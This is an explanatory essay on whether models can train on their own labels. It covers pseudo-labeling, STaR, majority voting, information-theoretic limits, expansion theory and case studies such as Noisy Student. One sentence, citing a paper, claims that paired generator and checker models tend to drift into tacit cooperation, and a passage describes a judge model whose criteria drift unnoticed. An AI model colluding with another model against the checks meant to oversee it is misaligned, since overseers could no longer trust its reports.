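# Can an AI system label its own training data? The circularity objection and the need for human labels

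## What it means for a model to label its own training data

Self-labeling means training a model on labels that the same model, or an earlier version of it, produced. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "spam" for an email or a worked solution for an algebra problem. People have traditionally supplied the labels, but human labeling is slow and costs money, while unlabeled emails and unsolved problems are almost free. Engineers therefore have a reason to let the model do the labeling. The objection is that this looks circular, because the model seems to have nothing to learn from examples it can already label correctly and seems bound to learn its own mistakes from the rest. Whether the objection holds depends on what exactly the model does and on what people or other programs contribute to the process.

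### The vocabulary

The ground truth for an example is the answer that counts as correct, whoever or whatever establishes it. We can find 17 × 23 with a calculator, but only the recipient can say whether she wanted a newsletter. A label can differ from the ground truth, as when a tired annotator marks a bank's real security alert as spam. If a model guesses the label and training then treats the guess as correct, the guess is a pseudo-label. The name comes from Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013), which used the class a neural network rated most probable as the target for further training. So if a filter gives an email a 0.93 chance of being spam, the pseudo-label is "spam", and the training data omits the 0.07 chance that it isn't.

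Some tasks have no single right answer to use as a label. For those, a preference label records which of two responses is better, as when a reader prefers one of two summaries of an article. Engineers can use many such labels to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any single response a score, such as 0.8 for a clear summary and 0.3 for a rambling one.

Labels enter training in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that already has general abilities and trains it further on answers to imitate, such as good replies to 5,000 customer questions. In reinforcement learning, the label is a score for the model's own output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. In mathematics, the score can be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The Chinese company DeepSeek scaled up this scheme to train its R1 reasoning model, according to *Label-Free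 Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026).

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters at one moment of training, such as the spam filter after its first thousand updates. The "self" in self-labeling is somewhat loose, because the labels can come from an earlier version of the model being trained. *Continuous Pseudo-Labeling from the Start* (Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues, 2022) describes two approaches from speech recognition. Earlier systems trained a model, used it to transcribe unlabeled audio, and trained a new model on the transcripts. More recent systems take the transcripts from a very recent version of the model that is still in training.

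### The self-training loop on 10,200 emails

Self-training is self-labeling run as a loop: label the unlabeled examples with the model, train on the labels, repeat. Suppose people have sorted 200 emails into spam and not spam, and another 10,000 sit unlabeled on a server. A first model learns from the 200 and gets 90% of new emails right. (Anyone who knows that figure knows it because people labeled some further emails and kept them out of training.)

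In the crudest version, the first model labels all 10,000 emails. About 9,000 of the labels are right and 1,000 are wrong, and nothing marks which ones are wrong. A second model then trains on 10,200 examples, nearly a tenth of them mislabeled.

Most practitioners are more selective about which labels they use. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard algorithm, in which the model labels only the examples on which its confidence exceeds a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6,000 emails clear the threshold and the model labels 97% of them correctly, which leaves 180 wrong labels. The other 820 mistakes would be among the remaining 4,000 emails, where the model would be right less than 80% of the time. A second model trains on 6,200 examples, under 3% of them mislabeled, and applies the same threshold to the remaining 4,000. The process repeats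 until no emails remain or none of those remaining clears the threshold.

The threshold is difficult to set. A low one lets in more wrong labels, while a very high one, as Amini and colleagues point out, relies heavily on the model's confidence scores, which can be skewed when they are based on a small labeled sample. Some methods therefore accept a fixed proportion of the most confident guesses and raise the proportion each round, while others adjust the threshold during training.

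There is also the matter of how much a guess should count next to a human label. In the standard version, training minimizes roughly this quantity, plus a term that penalizes needlessly complicated models:

(average error on human-labeled examples) + γ × (average error on pseudo-labeled examples)

The engineer chooses γ. Because each group has its own average, setting γ to 1 gives the 200 human-labeled emails the same total weight as the 6,000 pseudo-labeled ones, so each human label counts as much as thirty pseudo-labels. Lee kept the corresponding weight at zero early in training, while the network's guesses were still poor, and then raised it slowly to 3. On images of handwritten digits, with 600 human labels, adding the pseudo-labeled images cut the error rate from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee used another 1,000 labeled digits to choose the settings, so the result depended on more than 600 human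 labels.

A much older experiment had almost the same proportion of labeled to unlabeled examples as the email case. Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, wanted a program to determine whether "plant" in a sentence meant a living thing or a factory. He had 7,538 uses of the word, and he picked two seed words instead of labeling the uses one at a time. Every "plant" near "life" was labeled a living thing (82 cases) and every "plant" near "manufacturing" a factory (106 cases), which left 7,350 unlabeled. The algorithm then found other words that appeared with each group, such as "animal" for the first and "employee" for the second, used them to label more sentences, and repeated the process. It labeled 97.1% of the uses correctly, compared with 97.7% for the same type of classifier trained on hand labels.

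Across the twelve words Yarowsky tested, the two-seed version averaged 90.6% and the hand-labeled version 96.1%. More than half of that gap comes from the word "sake" (benefit, or the drink), on which the loop scored 59.6%, far below the 82.8% it would have scored by always guessing the more common sense. With seeds from dictionary definitions, the same loop reached 95.8% on that word. When a person tagged a list of telltale words for each test word, which typically took under two minutes, the average over the twelve rose to 95.5%. The loop did nearly all the labeling in every run, but its accuracy could change greatly with the small amount of information that came from outside it.

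Implementations also differ in whether a label can change after the model assigns it. In the algorithm Amini and colleagues give, a pseudo-labeled example permanently leaves the unlabeled pool and keeps its label. Lee's network recomputed every pseudo-label at each update. Yarowsky returned an example to the unlabeled pool whenever its probability fell back below the threshold, and reported that this typically corrected early misclassifications, though some strong but misleading clues could become "entrenched".

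### Who made the input, who made the label, who chose what to keep

"The model trains on its own data" can describe very different arrangements, because an example's input, its label, and the decision to include it in the training set can each come from a different source. In the spam case, other people wrote the emails, the model labeled them, and its confidence determined which examples went into the training set.

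STaR, a 2022 method by Zelikman and colleagues, teaches language models to reason. As *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the model writes out solutions to existing problems and is fine-tuned only on those that reach the correct final answer. The model writes all the labels (the solutions), but selecting them requires an answer key. Although the key contains no solutions, it is an external signal, meaning information about correctness that does not come from the model being trained. A similar method from the same year, by Huang and colleagues, uses no answer key. It samples many solutions to each problem and keeps those that agree with the majority. The two methods differ sharply on the circularity objection because only STaR uses an external signal.

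The outside information can come in through the label instead. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) had a small language model write short Lua programs and predict what each would print. An interpreter then ran the programs and supplied the true output. A program went into the training pool if the model got it wrong at least once in four tries. The model therefore trained on problems it wrote itself, selected by its own errors, but this was not self-labeling because the interpreter supplied every label. Accuracy on a freshly drawn exam of 2,340 programs rose from 8.3% to 16.7% over three rounds. This result calls for some caution, since the first round gained nothing and the follow-up missed the success criteria that Schröder had registered for it.

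| Arrangement | Who made the input | Who made the label | Who or what chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam self-training | people | the model | the model's confidence |
| STaR | people | the model | known answers |
| Majority vote | people | the model | agreement among the model's samples |
| Schröder's Lua programs | the model | an interpreter | the model's errors |
| Distillation | usually people | another model | whoever runs the training |
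| Self-supervised learning | people | the text itself | whoever assembled the text |
| Wholly generated text | the model | the model | varies |

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If a firm has a large commercial model label its 10,000 emails and trains a small filter on the result, no human has labeled those emails, but the filter is learning from a separate model that may well be more capable. Some methods combine distillation with self-labeling. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026), a teacher model supplies one answer as the known good example, and the small model is shown that example when it judges a group of its own candidate answers. The paper's stated reason for keeping a teacher is that training signals a model produces entirely by itself are often unstable and tend to drift.

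Self-supervised learning, which gives language models most of their early training, has little to do with self-labeling, despite its name. The model predicts the next word of a sentence that somebody wrote, and the word the writer used is the label. If the sentence is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model is given everything before "mat", the label is "mat" regardless of what the model predicts.

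A model can also generate all of its training text, writing the questions as well as the answers. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) calls this synthetic generation, in which new training data comes directly from the model's own parameters. The spam loop had 10,000 real emails, which carry information about what emails are like even without labels. A model that writes its own emails lacks that source of information. Worries about model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models trained over generations on model-made data, mostly concern synthetic generation.

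The names researchers give their methods are a poor guide to how much outside help a model gets, because "no labels" tends to mean that nobody labeled anything at one particular stage of training. Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as a loop that runs without ongoing human annotation, but they explicitly allow teacher models and outside verifiers in it. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* takes its reward from a second model of a different family. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) is stricter and uses prompts alone, with no true answers and no outside reward model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that even methods in which a model grades its own responses often start from human-written prompts, an earlier round of supervised training, or a grading format that people designed.

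### A short history

Researchers have studied whether a machine can learn without a teacher for at least sixty years. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analyzed a machine that learns to detect a recurring pattern. With a teacher, the machine converges on the best possible detector. When its own output replaces the teacher, it no longer reaches the optimum, but "in any practical case it performs almost as well". Yarowsky's word-sense loop followed in 1995, and self-training became popular in language processing even though, as *Cross-Task Knowledge-Constrained Self Training* (2009) notes, it had little theory behind it. In 2013 Lee introduced pseudo-labels, a very simple version for neural networks. Language models then expanded what a label could be, from a choice of class to a whole solution or a verdict on one. STaR and the majority-vote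 method came in 2022, and in 2024 Yuan and colleagues published Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which one model writes several responses, grades them, and trains on pairs of its best and worst. TTRL, a 2025 method by Zuo and colleagues, turned the majority vote into a reward for reinforcement learning. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* states the objection to all such rewards, which is that if the model is consistently wrong, so that its samples agree on the error, training reinforces the error.

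## The circularity argument, premise by premise

The worry about consistent errors is one part of a larger argument against self-labeling. Critics seldom write the whole of it down, but its strongest form goes roughly like this:

1. The model makes its labels out of what it has already learned, plus chance.
2. Neither computation nor chance adds information about the right answers.
3. Training on the labels therefore can't give the model any information about the right answers that it lacked before.
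4. Some of the labels are wrong, and training on a wrong label makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.
5. The only thing available to catch a wrong label is the model that produced it.
6. For some tasks, nothing except the model's own opinion settles which labels are wrong in the first place.

If all six premises hold, self-labeling cannot improve a model and will usually make it worse. Nobody who relies on the model's own judgment will be able to detect the decline.

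The premises can fail separately, though. Premise 5 is false of STaR, because its answer key catches solutions with wrong final answers. Premise 4 would be false of a filter that made no mistakes, even if nobody checked it. It is therefore easier to treat the argument as four objections.

### The four objections in print

The "no new information" objection covers the first three premises. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give it a mathematical form. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem by which no processing of data can increase the information it holds about its source. Software can make a blurred photo of a number plate easier to read, but it can't recover a digit that left no trace in the photo. Let X be whatever determines the right answers, and let Z_t be the model after round t. If the training data in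 each round comes from the model alone, then everything the next model has from X must pass through the current one:

X → Z_t → self-made training data → Z_(t+1), and therefore I(X; Z_(t+1)) ≤ I(X; Z_t)

Here I(X; Z) is the mutual information, which measures how much the model reveals about the right answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), who defend self-training, grant in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that it cannot "create information that is not already in the model" but explain why it can still help.

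Error reinforcement is an older complaint. Zhu (2007) describes self-training in *Semi-Supervised Learning Literature Survey* and then notes that "a classification mistake can reinforce itself". Suppose the spam filter marks one real bank alert as spam. The next version learns to treat the bank's stock phrases as a sign of spam and marks more of the bank's emails as spam, with more confidence.

The objection that there is no independent check comes up most often when one language model grades another. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compares the practice to "a fifth-grader grading their own essays". She argues that the problem is using the same approach to produce and grade the work, regardless of the model's quality. Her subject is evaluation, but the same problem arises when a grade is used as a training label.

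Finally, there may be no standard of correctness. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, argue that for search results, "only humans can provide a gold standard for the evaluation of usefulness". *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) argues more broadly that a system generating its own training data "lacks an intrinsic criterion for distinguishing beneficial from detrimental data". It adds that using a second model as a checker probably wouldn't help, because such pairs tend to drift into tacit cooperation.

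### If every label happened to be right

To tell whether the objection is to label quality or to self-labeling itself, suppose the spam filter labels all 10,000 emails correctly, by skill or luck. If the objection still applies, it is to self-labeling itself, and no improvement in the labels will answer it. Otherwise, it is to label quality, and better labels would answer it.

If all the labels are correct, the loop has no errors to reinforce. Experiments have to determine how much damage it does when 3% or 10% of the labels are wrong.

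The "no new information" premise still holds, and it is strongest here, because a filter that already gets every email right has very little to learn from its own answers. But if a model and people each label the same 10,000 emails correctly, the two sets of labels are identical, and the same training on either would produce the same new model. The objection therefore has to be about how a model could become better than the one that did the labeling, rather than about the quality of the labels.

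Even there it rules out less than it seems to, because a model can become more accurate without gaining information. Imagine a filter that gives every spam email a 0.6 chance of being spam and every genuine email a 0.4 chance. Its scores separate the two groups perfectly, so they hold as much information about which emails are spam as the scores of a filter that gives spam a 1 and genuine email a 0. But if each filter picks its answers at random using its own probabilities, the first is wrong 40% of the time and the second is never wrong. Training could turn the first into the second without adding any information about which emails are spam. Huang and colleagues call this kind of change sharpening, meaning that a model's probability moves toward answers it already rates highly. They describe the gain as computational rather than statistical.

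This argument can also be made true by definition, but that doesn't settle much. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) counts any change in a model's predictions that comes from training on its own output as forgetting, and itself calls the resulting explanation of degradation "tautological". By that definition, the filter that moves from 0.6 to 1 on real spam has forgotten something, even though every user would prefer the new version.

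The premise that there is no independent check also holds up. Correct labels train a model equally well whether or not anyone has checked them, but without a check nobody has grounds for believing they are correct. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) likens the situation to the Gettier problem, a puzzle in philosophy about justified beliefs that are true only by luck, such as the right time read off a stopped clock. The paper argues that a stronger judge model can't fix this, because its approval is another generated claim and not an observation of the world.

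This premise rests on a theorem about software that treats a judge model's output as if it were an observation. The theorem shows that in such software, generated claims help determine the status of other generated claims. A judge that is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, still provides evidence, much as a second doctor's opinion does, so the theorem doesn't show that the judge's approval is worthless. Researchers can measure whether two models' mistakes are related, so the objection seems to be fundamentally conceptual but also to raise a large empirical question.

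Clarke and Dietz have an experiment that shows good labels and a bad check side by side. TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, had used a language-model tool called UMBRELA in 2024 to grade how relevant each passage was to a query. Clarke and Dietz took the submitted systems, reordered their results by UMBRELA's grades, and then scored them with the same grades. By human judgment the reordering improved the systems, so the grades were useful labels. As a measuring instrument, however, they had become useless. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1, while human labels put the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72. Among the top five systems, the reported correlation means that UMBRELA and the human assessors disagreed about which was better in seven of the ten possible pairs. (The human judgments covered only 27 queries, so the exact ordering at the top is shaky.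 The gap in scores is too large to put down to that.)

The test is hard to apply to "no standard of correctness", because supposing that every label is right means supposing that something makes it right. For 17 × 23, arithmetic makes the label right, so the objection no longer applies. For the newsletter, only the recipient's wishes can make the label right, so "every label is right" has no definite meaning if we leave the recipient out. The objection therefore seems conceptual only for tasks whose answers depend on what people want or judge.

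These verdicts are provisional, because three of the four objections turn out to depend on how a particular loop works.

### Where the argument holds exactly

In one kind of loop the pessimistic conclusion is a matter of simple mathematics. Suppose a model trains on its own random samples and nobody alters or selects them. A filter that gives an email a 0.7 chance of being spam would then label it "spam" seven times in ten and "not spam" three times in ten. Each training step nudges the model's parameters in the direction that makes the sampled label more probable. That direction is ∇ log p(y|x), the gradient of the log-probability of label y for input x. Averaged over the labels the model might draw, the nudges cancel:

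E over y drawn from p(y|x) of ∇ log p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x) · ∇p(y|x) / p(y|x) = ∇ Σ p(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

The middle step works because the model draws each label with probability p(y|x), and the derivative of log p(y|x) divides by that same probability, so the two cancel. This leaves the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because the sum is 1 whatever the parameters are.

For example, with the 0.7 email, a "spam" label pushes the filter's log-odds of spam up by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and a "not spam" label pushes them down by 0.7. The filter draws "spam" more often but moves less each time it does, so the average push is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. On average the filter stays at 0.7, whether or not the email is spam.

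Now suppose the filter always uses the likelier label, as Lee's pseudo-labels do. Every label is then "spam", so every update raises the probability of spam. With a step size of 1 on the log-odds, the probability goes from 0.70 to 0.76, then 0.80, then 0.83, and continues toward 1. This happens whether or not the email is spam, so if it is a genuine bank alert, the filter assigns more and more probability to the wrong label.

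Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested the cancellation on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its own answers. They tracked its entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next words. With unaltered samples and a single training pass over each answer, entropy barely moved, from 0.292 in the first round to 0.296 in the fifth. They ran this version only once, but the result matches what the mathematics predicts.

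Their standard loop differed in two small ways, both common practice. It trained on each answer twice, and it cut off the least likely words when generating answers. Entropy then fell from 0.293 to 0.117. The second pass matters because the model has already changed by then, so the old answer is no longer a fair sample of its current probabilities, and training on it again pulls the model toward that answer. The cutoff matters because it made the model choose any word that had at least a 95% chance. This happened at 73% of steps initially and 90% after five rounds, so the cutoff's sharpening effect grew as the model became sharper.

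Despite that movement, the model learned nothing measurable. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions went from 57.3% to 56.7%. On the fifth of the questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

A similar standstill occurs in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. If we use the line y = 2x + 1 to label two new points and then fit a line to them, we get y = 2x + 1 back. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) shows that this holds for any number of weights as long as each round has at least as many fresh inputs as weights. With fewer inputs, several sets of weights fit the labels equally well. The model then changes, and each round discards some noise along with some of the real pattern.

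Large systems never satisfy the conditions exactly, and the cancellation holds only on average. A finite set of samples will shift a model slightly, and over many rounds these random shifts can accumulate into model collapse. But the simple loop doesn't seem to produce improvement at a larger scale either. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues repeatedly trained OLMo-2 language models on their own output and found that naive self-training improved neither their prediction of text nor their performance on other tasks.

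### What breaks the standstill

Training a model on labels that differ systematically from its own random samples will change the model, but not necessarily for the better.

Voting is one way to do it. If the filter draws a hundred labels for the 0.7 email and keeps the majority, it will almost certainly keep "spam", as if it always took the likelier label. A milder way is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favors likely answers. At temperature 1 the filter labels this email "spam" 70% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so about 84% of the time. If training still uses temperature 1, the average push toward "spam" is the difference, about 0.14.

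Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Can Help Itself*, built a training method on this difference, with no answer key and no filtering. They sampled solutions to mathematics problems at a low temperature and raised it to 1 during training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an average score of 55.0 across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.6 when sampling and training both used temperature 1 throughout. The untrained model scored 38.2 at temperature 1, so the equal-temperature version also improved, but it took two training steps from each batch of samples and so wasn't the exact case. A fairer baseline is the untrained model answering at a better temperature, which scored 43.7. Only two of the nine starting models showed a gain over this kind of baseline that was clearly different from zero. This is about what one would expect, since the method strengthens whatever a model already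 prefers and can only help where those preferences tend to be right.

The cancellation holds for each email separately, so a filter that samples its labels at random gains nothing on average from new emails, however many there are. New emails start to matter once something else stops the updates from cancelling. Suppose an email contains "lottery", which the filter has already learned, and "wire transfer", which it has never seen, and the filter gives the email a 0.97 chance of being spam. If the filter rounds this up to "spam", training pushes every word in the email slightly towards spam, including "wire transfer". The filter has then learned something about a phrase that no human label covered. Yarowsky's program got from "life" to "animal" in much the same way.

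A verifier, meaning whatever judges a single proposed answer, differs from all of these because the direction of the push can depend on the truth. Suppose the filter samples labels for the 0.7 email as before, but the recipient throws out the wrong ones. If the email is spam, only the "spam" labels remain, and the average push per draw is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 upward. If it isn't spam, only the "not spam" labels remain, and the average push per draw is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 downward. In both cases the filter moves toward the right answer, even though it wrote every label it trained on.

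In the mathematics of Li, Sun and Deng, the recipient adds a term to the bound:

I(X; Z_(t+1)) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t)

S is the external signal, and the new term is the information S provides about the right answers beyond what the model already has. If the judge is a copy of the model and uses no other information, the term is zero and the original limit applies. The formula gives only an upper bound, so training can still fail to use the information in the signal.

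### Learning from one's own estimates

Machine learning had harmless forms of recursion long before language models. A well-known one is temporal-difference learning, in which a program estimates V(s), the total reward it can still expect from situation s. After moving to a new situation s′ and receiving reward r, the program applies this rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The step size α controls how far the estimate moves, and γ controls how much later rewards count. The target, r + γV(s′), includes another of the program's own estimates, so the program is partly labeling its own data.

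Suppose the program predicts how many minutes are left on a bus route, with minutes taking the place of rewards, α at 0.5 and γ at 1. It predicts 30 minutes from stop A and 24 from stop B. The bus actually takes 12 minutes from A to B and 18 more to the terminus. On the first trip, the target for A is 12 + 24 = 36, so the program raises its estimate from 30 to 33. This makes the estimate worse, because 30 was correct and the error at B has spread to A. But the same trip improves the estimate for B, from 24 to 21, because the remaining 18 minutes are measured and the time left at the terminus is zero. Over more trips, the estimates approach 18 for B and 30 for A.

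The measured minutes do all the work here. Without them, the rule would pull each estimate toward the next one until the program predicted zero minutes from everywhere, in perfect agreement with itself. (Even with real measurements, success isn't guaranteed if a neural network stores the estimates in place of a simple table, since they can then diverge.)

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, relied on its own output much more heavily and learned without any human games. Its neural network took a board position and produced a probability for each move and a forecast of the winner. The program played against itself, choosing its moves by searching through possible continuations. Each position then supplied two training targets, the move probabilities from the search and the eventual winner of the game. The program produced the positions, moves and search results, but the rules of Go determined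 the winner. If the programmers had used the network's current forecast as the target for that same forecast, the error would have been zero in every position and the forecast would never have improved.

Li, Sun and Deng describe a loop with no rules or measurements of this kind. They had a judge model infer from a conversation what the user wanted from a reply, then decide whether the reply met those criteria. Each new version of the judge trained on the previous version's output. The judge accepted a smaller share of the replies each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the replies never changed. They report this from ongoing work and give no figures. The judge's criticisms seemed plausible in each round, so someone who read only the latest batch would have had little reason to suspect the criteria had drifted.

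## What unlabeled examples add to a model's own labels

In that loop the replies stayed the same from round to round, but the spam filter has never seen its 10,000 unlabeled emails before. Li, Sun and Deng's bound assumes that each round's training data comes from the model alone, whereas here the model supplies only the labels.

The unlabeled emails can therefore take the place of the external signal S in the formula if they carry some information about the right answers. If spam emails tend to resemble one another and differ from genuine ones, a large set of unlabeled emails will show roughly where the boundary between the two kinds lies. But if spam were scattered at random among the genuine emails, even knowing exactly how all emails are distributed would be almost useless for finding it. Amini and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the theoretical literature, that unlabeled data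 helps only if the distribution of the inputs is related to the labels.

The usual guess about that relationship is the cluster assumption, that examples in the same group mostly share a class. A class can contain several groups. Spam, for example, could include a lottery group and a pharmacy group, as long as few genuine emails fall in either. A closely related assumption, low-density separation, is that the boundary between classes runs through regions with few examples.

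### Ten emails and two human labels

Suppose we describe each email only by how many links it contains. Six genuine emails have 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 links, and four spam emails have 10, 11, 12 and 13. A person labels two of the ten, the one with 1 link as "not spam" and the one with 10 links as "spam". The first filter puts its boundary halfway between them, at 5.5 links, and labels the other eight emails. It gets seven right but marks the email with 6 links as spam.

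A second filter that only had to reproduce these labels could put its boundary at 5.5 again, and nothing would change. So let each email without a human label take the majority label of its neighbors, meaning the emails with at most 3 links more or fewer. The email with 6 links has neighbors with 3, 4 and 5 links, all marked "not spam", so its label switches. No other label changes. All ten are now right, and a filter trained on them would put its boundary somewhere between 6 and 10. The correction came from the gap in that range, which the two labeled emails could not have revealed by themselves. (They were still necessary, because without them the procedure could find two groups but not which one is spam.)

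This can go wrong in two ways. First, the email with 6 links might really be spam, from a spammer who uses few links. Its neighbors would then overwrite a correct label, and the link counts would not reveal the mistake because they would be the same either way. Second, the first filter might be too inaccurate. With a boundary at 2.5, it would mark the emails with 3, 4, 5 and 6 links as spam. The email with 2 links would then have three neighbors marked "spam" and one marked "not spam", so the vote would replace its correct label with a wrong one.

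### The expansion condition

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved a general result of this kind. In their setting, two photos are neighbors if small alterations, such as a slight shift, could turn both into the same picture. Their expansion condition requires every small set of examples to have a neighborhood several times its own size:

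P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c · P_i(V), 1} for every set V with P_i(V) ≤ a

Here P_i(V) is the share of class i that lies in V, N(V) is V plus its neighbors, and c is the expansion factor. The limit a restricts the condition to small sets. In the email example, each genuine email has at least three neighbors in its own class, so a single email expands by a factor of at least 4.

They also need the classes to be well separated. Let μ be an upper limit on the share of examples whose true class could change under one of the small alterations. Training then pursues two aims at once, to match the pseudo-labels and to give neighbors the same answer. The model that does best on a weighted combination of the two satisfies

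error of the new model ≤ 2/(c − 1) × error of the pseudo-labels + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

If c is 5, 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong and μ is 0.1%, the new model is wrong at most 5.25% of the time. The first fraction is below 1 only when c is above 3. The theorem requires this, and also requires the first model to be wrong on less than a third of each class.

The proof compares how many of the first filter's labels the new filter would contradict by keeping a mistake and by correcting it. If the new filter must always give neighboring emails the same label, the six genuine emails must all share one label, because they form a chain of neighbors. Marking them all "spam" contradicts five of the first filter's labels, and marking them all "not spam" contradicts one. The filter that best fits the flawed labels therefore corrects the mistake. With the first boundary at 2.5, "spam" contradicts two labels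 and "not spam" contradicts four, so the best-fitting filter marks all six genuine emails as spam. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because the first filter was wrong on two-thirds of the class.

The condition is hard to check on real data because it concerns all possible inputs of a class, and the photos in any training set are nearly always too far apart to be neighbors. Wei and colleagues used an image generator, BigGAN, to stand in for the full range of photos. They found misclassified pictures with correctly classified pictures close by, while the nearest pictures in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. This makes expansion plausible for images, though the evidence comes from generated ones.

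### How little unlabeled data can promise

In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, a paper on the pessimistic side of the theory, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) gave the learner perfect knowledge of how the inputs are distributed, as if it had endless unlabeled examples. They then asked how many labels this would save without any assumptions about how the labels relate to the inputs.

The simplest kind of rule is a cutoff on a line, such as "everything above this score is spam". By known bounds, about 6,000 labels are enough to get the error below 0.05% with 95% confidence, without unlabeled data. If the exact distribution of scores is also known, about 3,700 are enough, and no method can guarantee the result with fewer than about 2,300. As the required confidence increases, knowing the distribution comes closer to halving the number of labels needed.

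This is because we can treat the line like a strip of rubber. By stretching some parts and squeezing others, we can make any smooth distribution even, and a cutoff remains a cutoff. So in the worst case, the groups and gaps in the original data make no difference. The saving comes from placing the cutoff well. A method that knows the distribution can put the cutoff where it splits in half the emails between the last example labeled "not spam" and the first labeled "spam".

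Ben-David and colleagues proved similar limits for some more complicated rules on a line, and conjectured that unlabeled data never saves more than a constant factor, whatever the type of rule. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) replied in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* with a result they describe as going "in the other direction". In 2019, *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, by Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues, still described the conditions for improvement as "not fully understood yet".

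These limits don't contradict Wei and colleagues' expansion theorem. Ben-David and colleagues let the true boundary fall anywhere, including through the middle of a dense group, while the theorem assumes that most such cases don't occur. The dispute is therefore about whether such assumptions hold for the tasks people care about. Even under a strict version of the cluster assumption, Ben-David and colleagues show that unlabeled data reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of roughly d, the number of measurements that describe each example. If an email is described only by its number of links, d is 1 and unlabeled data can save almost no labels. A photo has many thousands of pixels, so the limit allows a much larger saving.

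They also show that looking for gaps can mislead even when each class forms one tidy group. Suppose the spam scores of genuine emails form a bell curve centered on 0 and those of spam form one centered on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is at 1, but the curves overlap so much that 1 is the most crowded point of the combined data. In another of their examples, the curves are centered on 0 and 4, and the second is wider. The combined data now has a gap, but a filter that puts its boundary at the sparsest point there makes about a quarter more mistakes than the best possible filter.

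No one can tell from the unlabeled data alone whether the groups match the classes. Someone has to look up the true labels of at least some examples.

### Three systems that trained on their own labels

By this standard, the most informative evidence comes from systems that researchers tested on outside labels. Three well-known examples, from 2019 to 2023, are no longer recent, but they are large and their developers described the procedure.

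The earliest is Noisy Student, which Xie, Luong and colleagues built at Google and described in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019). ImageNet is a collection of over a million photos that people have sorted into a thousand categories. A first network, the teacher, learned from these human labels. It then labeled photos from a separate collection of about 300 million, whose existing labels Xie and colleagues ignored. They kept photos on which a small network had a confidence above 0.3, took at most 130,000 per category, and duplicated photos in the categories that fell short. This gave 130 million training images, 81 million of them distinct. A larger network, the student, trained on the human-labeled and teacher-labeled photos together and then became the teacher for the next round.

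The student's first guess was right on 87.6% of ImageNet test photos after one round, 88.1% after two and 88.4% after three. The same large network scored 85.5% when trained on the human labels alone, so self-training cut its errors by a fifth. On a test set of especially difficult photos, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 83.7%. The third round used twice as many pseudo-labeled photos for each human-labeled one, so better labels may not explain its small gain. More rounds might not have kept helping, since error eventually rises again in the linear models of Wu and colleagues.

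The student's larger size can explain only part of this gain. When Xie and colleagues made the student the same size as its teacher and ran a single round, accuracy still rose by around 0.8 points at every size they tried. They also list another system that trained on the same 300 million photos with the collection's own rough labels and reached 87.5%. Its design was different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, but the pseudo-labels were evidently not a poor substitute.

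AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, applied the method to a problem where outside labels are very slow to obtain. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, and determining one structure in a laboratory takes months to years. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), experiments had covered around 100,000 distinct proteins, out of billions of known sequences. The team trained an initial model on the experimental structures and used it to predict structures for 355,993 further sequences. They kept the high-confidence predictions and trained the same kind of network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from the predictions and 25% from experiments.

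Jumper and colleagues write that this "considerably improves the accuracy", but show the size of the gain only in a chart. The network was already highly accurate without the step. They had good grounds for trusting its confidence scores, which had a correlation of 0.76 with measured accuracy on 10,795 protein chains from experiments published after the training data.

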